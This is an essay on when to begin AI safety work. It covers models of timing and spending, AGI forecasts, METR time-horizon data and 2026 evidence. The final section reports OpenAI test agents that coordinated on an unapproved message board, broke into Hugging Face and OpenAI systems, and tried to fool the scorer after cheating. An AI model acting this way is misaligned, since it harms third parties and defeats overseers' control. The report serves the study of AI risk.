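The few cases on record suggest that safety measures take years to develop and put into effect. Learning from human preferences took five years to get from a research paper to InstructGPT, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models took more than four years to get from proposal to application. Nobody has finished this work for superintelligence, the case that matters most, so there is no record of how long it takes. People usually find out how long a hard problem takes by working on it, as the organisers of the Dartmouth conference did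 after allowing two months for theirs. Starting some work early is therefore also a way to learn whether the rest can wait.

### Early work that brings the danger closer

The most uncomfortable objection comes from people who also worry about AI. A commenter under *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic and others think AI could come soon, decide they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and then push the forefront forward. Another replied that such companies exist to build AGI and would do so whatever reasons they gave. History gives the complaint some support. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists the founding of OpenAI in 2015 among the signs that AI safety was becoming mainstream, and seven years later OpenAI released ChatGPT.

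Nuclear weapons are a worrying precedent for early action, because one of the people who foresaw them also helped to bring them about. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, recalls that H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs in a novel of 1914 and thought their horror would lead to a world government. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell tell that story as a warning to people who bet against human ingenuity. Szilard tried to keep the idea secret, but he later feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and his appeal to Roosevelt helped to start the research that led to the American bomb.

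The rule can account for this. Suppose that starting now brings dangerous AI forward by s years. People who start now are then late if A − s is less than L, or equivalently if A is less than L + s, while people who wait are late if A is less than L + t. Starting now therefore lowers the chance of being late as long as s is smaller than t. In the sceptic's case, work that brought AI forward by five years would leave a 17.5% chance of being late, against 25% for waiting ten years. That would remove half the benefit of starting early, and work that brought AI forward by ten years would remove all of it.

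This slightly overstates the case for starting early, because anyone preparing separately also loses those s years. It also seems unlikely that most safety research moves the date by nearly as much as the wait. A proof about off-switches probably doesn't move it at all, and a way to verify a treaty might move it later. The objection is far more serious for anyone who plans to make AI safe by founding another company that builds it.

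## Which work to do early and which to leave for later

Preparation consists of many jobs, and people can begin some of them years before others. The owner of the cracked roof, for example, can book a roofer in August and choose the tiles in September. The rule for waiting overlooks this because it sets a single starting date for all the work.

### Five effects of timing

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes one effect that favours working later and four that favour working earlier.

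The one consideration that favours later work is *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the less people know about the form it will take, so early work is more likely to be misdirected. A researcher who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might learn that some other part of AI mattered more, that companies would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have gone into policy. Similarly, MIRI's theory of idealised agents became much less useful when the industry built language models.

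*Course setting* is working out what to aim at. Suppose a foundation pays twenty doctoral students to study the safety of game-playing programs. If language models are going to matter more, the foundation gains far more by learning this in the first year than in the fifth.

*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability that take little to maintain. A regulator that trains its staff to test AI models can use their skills in later years on whatever models companies build.

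*Growth* is work that produces more workers or more money. A professor may train five safety researchers, who each train five more. Ord thought an hour of recruiting could lead to a hundred extra hours of later work, but he warned that a movement may lose its values or collapse if it grows too fast.

*Serial depth* matters when one stage has to finish before the next can start. Before inspectors can enforce a treaty that limits AI training, engineers have to invent a way to detect training, other engineers have to try to evade it, and governments have to agree to install it. Hiring more engineers does not let the second group start before the first has finished. Ord was least sure of this effect because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most, but legislation and treaties often take longer.

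He thought it plausible that specialist research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. Both figures were guesses. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He advised people to spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, then turn to specialist research.

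The advice about growth best matched what happened next. The field grew from a handful of people into a profession, and early recruits trained many of the later ones. Funding grew too. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) cites a rough estimate that funding committed to effective altruism, for all causes, rose by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, or more than sixfold overall.

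The advice to leave specialist research until later has a mixed record. Learning from human preferences was specialist research, published three years into Ord's decade, and the method later worked for language models too. Ord had allowed for some early research, but mostly for its side effects, such as showing whether the risk was credible and attracting academics. This case is consistent with his general view only if companies would soon have developed the method anyway, as some sceptics think.

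The decade in the schedule he proposed in 2014 ended in 2024, and his median estimate for the arrival of AI that could take over the world is now 2038. By that schedule, it is now time for specialist work.

### If the danger might come early

Ord's schedule suits a danger that arrives around 2040. If it arrives much sooner, the specialists won't have time to do their work. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), by his Oxford colleague Cotton-Barratt, tries to estimate how much weight to give that possibility. Cotton-Barratt compared AI that reaches roughly human level within 20 years ("soon") with AI that does so 20 to 70 years from now ("later"), and asked which an extra unit of safety work should prepare for.

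His main assumption is that returns diminish in a particular way. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. Suppose it is equally likely to need 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years of one researcher's time. Raising the total effort from 10 to 100 then adds as much to the chance of success as raising it from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step costs a hundred times more. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total work, and one more researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1 ÷ total. He also assumed at first that extra work does not change how much other people do. This gives

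value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total work it will have received by the time people need the answer. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at his institute. The median ratios between the two problems were 0.22 for p, 1.5 for n and 10 for r, which multiply to 3.3. These researchers thought an early arrival less than a quarter as likely as a later one, but on their figures extra work on the early problem was over three times as valuable, mainly because the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total.

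The formula gives the value of only the next unit of work, but it can be extended to a whole budget. Suppose everyone else will put 1,000 researcher-years into the "soon" problem and 10,000 into the "later" one, and a funder has 4,000 more to assign. She should give roughly the first 1,530 to the "soon" problem, until its advantage disappears. After that, she should give it about 22 researcher-years for every 100 she gives to the "later" problem. She ends up splitting her budget almost evenly, with about 1,980 researcher-years on "soon" and 2,020 on "later".

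Early work is much more valuable when the field is small. If others were putting only 100 researcher-years into the "soon" problem, the first extra year on it would be worth 33 times as much as a year on the later one. If they were putting in 3,300, the two would be worth the same. Early work is also more valuable when the danger is nearer. If the two periods were equally likely, as they nearly are in Ord's forecast of 2026, the original ratio of 3.3 would rise to 15. But many more people work on AI safety now than in 2015, which lowers the value of each new recruit.

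The estimates varied so much that combining the lowest figure for each term gives a ratio of 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which work done now attracts more work later. This lowers the ratio to 0.66, favouring the later problem, because work on it has longer to multiply. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded that neither kind of work was so much better that people should drop the other. He leaned towards doing more for the early case, partly because careers devoted to it will probably look wasted afterwards, which puts people off.

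*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that which timeline to plan for depends on what a person has to offer. It suggests that experienced researchers who can start at once should probably concentrate on the possibility that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. Donors may do better to plan for 2035, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars at short notice. Forethought calls the note rough and is not very confident in it.

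The note also gives examples of work that helps only if AI comes late but must begin early. A student who hears about AI safety this year may be a senior researcher by 2045, and a candidate for state office may be in national government by then. Anyone who postpones such work because they expect AI to come late will miss its benefits.

### What Charles Jones would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of national income people should give up to reduce the risk. He starts from the value American agencies place on an average life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

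In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would buy half of the possible reduction. The model counts only people alive today. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer moves a good deal when Jones changes one input at a time:

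| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP buys a fifth of the possible reduction | 7.2 |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count, in a number equal to those alive now | 29.5 |

With some inputs, the best budget is zero. In the baseline, people would pay about 60% of a year's GDP to remove the removable half of the risk. Multiplying that by the ten years and by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) gives 3, and the first dollar is worth spending only if the result is above 1. A risk of 0.1% would give 0.3, so it would be best to spend nothing. Andrew Ng's figure of one in 10 million is far below that. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best budget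 averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them, mostly those in which the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

In this model, a later danger is a reason to spread the effort out. If the danger is 20 years off instead of ten, yearly spending falls by about a third but continues for twice as long, so the total rises from about 1.6 years of GDP to about two.

However, the model assumes that money buys safety at the same rate from the first day, which Ord and Ng would dispute. It leaves out the difficulty of seeing far ahead and the option of saving money until people know more. Jones also had no measurements of how effective the spending would be, so he tried a wide range of figures. He told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford, that the right number "is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is about $310 billion a year. Cook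 and Corlouer assumed that donors had about $4 billion in all for AI risk in 2022, and a field of that size could not absorb nearly eighty times as much within a year without wasting most of it.

### When slower adoption pays

Governments can also choose how fast the economy adopts AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that speeds up output growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. In their example, the chance of a disaster from such uses is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot give it up. The damage is one to five times what those industries produce with it.

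Waiting is useful in this model because it gives people information about the risk. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. So the best course is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its misuse does more damage and because a few years' delay loses little when most of the benefit is far in the future. This result depends on large damages. If they are small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

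The value of waiting also depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm accumulates at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Gans replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that people may discover a harm only by using AI, in which case they learn nothing about it by waiting.

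Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 a year. Adopting it for one year has an expected value of 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. By the end of that year, people know whether the damage is real. If it isn't, which is 60% likely, they can continue and gain 1 in the second year. If it is, they can stop. The expected value over two years is therefore −0.2 + 0.6, or +0.4, so trying AI is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first year. If people could not stop after finding the damage, they would expect to lose another 0.2 in the second year, and it would be better not to start.

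People learn about AI's dangers both from wide use and from testing. How much harm flattering chatbots could do became clear only after millions of people had used them, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Gans's argument, like the case for learning from air crashes, works only for harms that people can survive and reverse.

Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest a compromise they call a *regulatory sandbox*. Industries in which misuse would do little damage may adopt AI whenever they like, while the most dangerous uses are delayed until the technology has a longer record. A clothing shop could use an AI agent years before a power station did. The regulator needs some idea beforehand of where the damage would be worst, and it needs the power to refuse permission, because firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt too early.

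### Saving for a better-informed future

The best remaining argument for waiting is that a donor who invests her funds will have more to spend in ten years, when researchers will also know more about the AI systems they have to make safe. She may also be able to use AI systems to do the research. Forethought points out that these would be far easier to deploy in large numbers than human researchers, provided that people could control them.

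Cook and Corlouer modelled this choice for a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. She can keep her money and earn a return, or spend it on research or on influence over developers. If the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, she should spend roughly 25 to 35% of her capital a year during the 2020s, but if it is 2050, she should spend about 5 to 15%. They estimate that actual spending is at most 3%. In another model of the same choice, from the forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI is likely to come soon. Its author says that the model is wrong, though perhaps not in the ways that matter.

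In Cook and Corlouer's model, saving works best when the problem is hard and the date is distant, because a small effort now would achieve almost nothing while a large one later might succeed. A donor who spends just what her investments earn also does fairly well, since the best schedule is usually only 5 to 15% better. A cautious donor can therefore preserve her capital without believing that early research is useless.

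Savings can disappear, however. On 24 October 2022, Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation, funded by a cryptocurrency fortune, among the donors with a crucial role in reducing AI risk. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks later. A donor can also die, change her mind or still have most of her money unspent when AI arrives.

A government that puts off AI safety and spends the money on something else cannot count on having more to spend later. It may still have chosen well if the other use was better, as Robin Hanson would argue. Even a government that saves the money has to fund early the things that money cannot buy quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes among these designing institutions for new areas of law and building enough public understanding that people need less time to catch up when decisions are due.

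A pause in AI development may be one of the measures to leave until late. Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die during a long delay from diseases that superintelligence might cure. In many of his models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. The result depends heavily on what people value. In slides on a similar trade-off, Jones (2025) finds that people who care little about risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for much faster growth, while more cautious people would accept 2% at most. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious people would accept about 25%.

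A late pause would let researchers study the actual system they were worried about, which answers Michael Littman's objection to early work. But Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, so governments would have to start training inspectors and negotiating with rival countries long before it began.

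## How far off the danger is: forecasts and their record

A government that wants to be able to pause AI development late, with inspectors trained well beforehand, needs some idea of when the danger will arrive. Forecasters' dates range from next year to the next century, partly because they are forecasting different things.

### Where the forecasts stand

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well on earlier forecasting questions. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May and used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the desk tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

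The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. With the 20% chance that it does not included, the probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. People may cite that forecast as a reason for calm, but it also implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, within 13 years.

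In late July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were much earlier: August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. Metaculus defines each by a list of tests.

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a narrower event. Its *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and surpasses people within about three years. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave new forecasts for an *automated coder*, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. These forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development.

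| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work, at a tolerable cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a chat test, a pronoun test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
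| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes stricter tests, including building a model car | October 2032 |
| One AI Futures forecaster, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% chance by January 2030 |

The two dates from 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines should be able to take over every occupation no later than they can do every task. The respondents put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks. Perhaps they thought of tests when asked about tasks, and of workplaces such as hospitals and building sites when asked about occupations.

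Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, asked some people for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen by a given year. In earlier rounds, the second group's answers tended to imply later dates.

### What the short forecasts assume

Kokotajlo's group extrapolates from *uplift*, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI's help. In its simplest model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

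Present uplift is uncertain, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. From there, the excess over 1 has to double almost nine times, so even a huge error about where AI stands today delays the automated coder by only two years, to the spring of 2030. A slower trend would delay it more. If the excess took a year to double, an uplift of 2 today would lead to an automated coder only in late 2030, and if the growth stopped, the forecast would give no date. People who expect the trend to continue therefore tend to get similar dates, while those who think something will interrupt it, as Yann LeCun does, can get almost any date.

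The model's results also depend on survey answers. In April, programmers at Anthropic estimated their own uplift from AI at a factor of 4 on average, which Kokotajlo's group thinks is probably too high. A separate METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

### What counts as a long timeline

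In her essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes how the debate has shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought human-level AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30 years, and concluded that everyone should concentrate on bias, surveillance and working conditions. In 2016, one writer took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

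By 2025, according to Toner, most forecasts put advanced AI three to twenty years away. At the short end, Ord cites Dario Amodei, who expected AI comparable to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. At the long end, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Erdil's timeline now counts as long, though it would have seemed fairly short ten years ago.

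Toner's point matters for deferral because people could argue that preparation could wait when AGI seemed thirty years away or more, but it may take about twenty years to agree a treaty, set up a new regulator and train a generation of researchers. However, her range describes the views of people who follow AI closely. A commenter on her essay reported that when somebody asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, they laughed and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may not have known the latest models, though the commenter suspected that people in technology did not know much physics either. The institute's experts also gave a 25% chance that AGI, if it comes this century, will arrive after 2065.

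### From minutes to hours

Many of those who shortened their forecasts were looking at a graph from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It plots each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR hires experienced programmers and machine-learning and security specialists to do the tasks, and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

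chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR's update with more tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It gave GPT-4 a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour and Claude Opus 4.5 five hours and 20 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The longest horizon had therefore doubled at least eight times in the roughly three years since GPT-4.

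METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few tasks that hard. By January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR changed the tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made progress look faster.

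A horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do a day's work in every job. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and computer security, and a computer can check the answers. METR compares the human times to those of a new employee who does not know the company's code. An experienced employee would often be much quicker.

The statistician William Fithian found a further problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early gains since GPT-4 less impressive, but not the later ones, because above 30 minutes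 the tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculates that horizons now grow tenfold a year, but expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from success, but they cannot keep multiplying that share once it is large.

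### Benchmarks and real work

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did much worse when a task needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

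In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam compares estimates based on METR's graph with figures from inside OpenAI and Google for AI agents' success at real research tasks. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and at OpenAI on tasks of about 16 minutes, after he allowed for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The estimates based on METR's graph were 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

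A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If success at real work doubled every four months, as benchmark horizons recently have, it would reach the benchmark's present level in 20 months. The gap alone therefore justifies adding only a year or two to a short timeline. Naam's more important claim is that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than benchmark horizons, and that the gap widened between June and October. If he is right, the delay could be far longer.

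OpenAI's own numbers are less clear-cut. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That puts their horizon at a 50% success rate at roughly two or three hours, not 16 minutes. An agent can get much better at long tasks while still failing one in five short ones. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

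The relevant success rate depends on the danger. A company that wants to replace its researchers needs reliable agents, so Naam's 80% is the more useful figure in that case, but a criminal can tolerate frequent failure.

### The alarm of November 2026

The evidence that changed forecasts most this autumn concerned Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, interviewing staff and examining data on unreleased models. They published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused this. Infobae's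 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their rough estimate that 80% of the present acceleration came from using AI in the research.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The scores come from tasks that are easy to verify, where AI does best, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. METR gave little weight to the most startling number, a twelvefold productivity gain that employees reported in informal polls.

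Many people in AI safety were convinced anyway. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. According to Mother Jones, most people in the field still expected such dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

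In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worried that others were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He advised against plans that fail if AI takes longer, and against plans that assume it will take longer.

### The forecasting record of both sides

Each side likes to quote the other's worst predictions. Forecasts by many people on a question with a clear answer are better evidence.

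In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophic risk, as Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school mathematicians. AI did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

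Forecasters came close to a similar miss in 2026. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, with more than seven months of the year left.

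Researchers have also changed their own forecasts considerably. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier.

People who expect fast progress have also been too cautious. Earlier this year, one group used data up to April to forecast how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. They predicted a 50% horizon of seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The group's later paper, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the figure for OpenAI's September model at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

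Optimists and alarmed experts have also made forecasts that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has said he spoke too broadly. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but six months later people still wrote most of the world's software.

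*AI 2027* has done better than these. Kokotajlo and his co-authors calculate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress has run at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. They were assessing their own forecast, but they also listed what it got wrong. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened, and a survey they used to track public attention showed no increase. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

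Sceptics have been most clearly wrong about what AI can do on tests, while their opponents have more often misjudged how soon AI would change workplaces and governments. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. The pattern gives some support to predictions that it will take a long time to automate every occupation. It gives much less support to the claim that dangerous abilities are decades away, because an ability can do harm inside a laboratory before any workplace adopts it.

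A track record of forecasts can't show when a catastrophe will come. Neither Christiano's six months nor Amodei's dates for a "country of geniuses" have passed yet.

### Do the sides differ only about when?

If worried people and sceptics disagreed only about when AI will become dangerous, better forecasts should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with 22 people from both sides, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group consisted of AI specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Both groups read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

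The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics, and discussion hardly changed either group's estimate. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

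The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow the arrival of powerful AI than about whether it would arrive. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the other group. The sceptics generally expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond.

The estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried. This suggests that many sceptics do mean "not yet", and that they have a delay of centuries in mind. But the question about the longer period also covered more outcomes, including a large fall in population and very low well-being, so the extra time cannot account for the whole change.

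For the sceptics, the time until AGI may be a poor estimate of T, the time until the danger arrives. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo about the automated coder can still expect a long and manageable period afterwards. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the institute, asking eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would happen to society if AI reached various hypothetical levels of ability. Specifying the level of ability separates disagreement about its consequences from disagreement about when AI will reach it.

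Davidson (2026), who is among those worried about AI, makes the same distinction in *Updates from METR report*. After the Anthropic findings, he became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that this would lead to runaway improvement. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on scarce chips, and better AI does not by itself supply more chips. A doubling of speed means that such limits have not yet stopped the acceleration, but they could still stop it later.

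## Whether present systems are already a threat: the evidence of 2026

Forecasts of runaway improvement concern machines that nobody has built yet. The claim that present systems cannot cause a catastrophe is easier to check, and AI agents provided a lot of relevant evidence in 2026 by breaking into other organisations' computers. Whether that makes them a threat depends on what kind of harm the speaker has in mind, so this section distinguishes three thresholds.

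1. *Real damage.* An AI system harms people or organisations that never agreed to the risk.
2. *Help with mass harm.* A system makes it materially easier for people to kill or injure large numbers of others, compared with what they could do without it.
3. *Catastrophe beyond human control.* A system acts in ways that people cannot stop, and does harm on the scale of the Lords committee's 1,000 deaths or £10 billion.

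The claim that AI is not yet a catastrophic threat is consistent with any amount of evidence that AI does ordinary damage. It is false only if present systems can give a terrorist decisive help or cause a disaster on their own.

### Real damage

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. The test began on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents, most of which OpenAI intended to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unapproved message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack.

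According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's network and by 19 July had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were impossible, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so breaking into another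 company did not improve their scores.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

The warning also came earlier than the dates of the attack suggest. One OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the sighting. The company took nearly two months from then to understand what its agents were doing.

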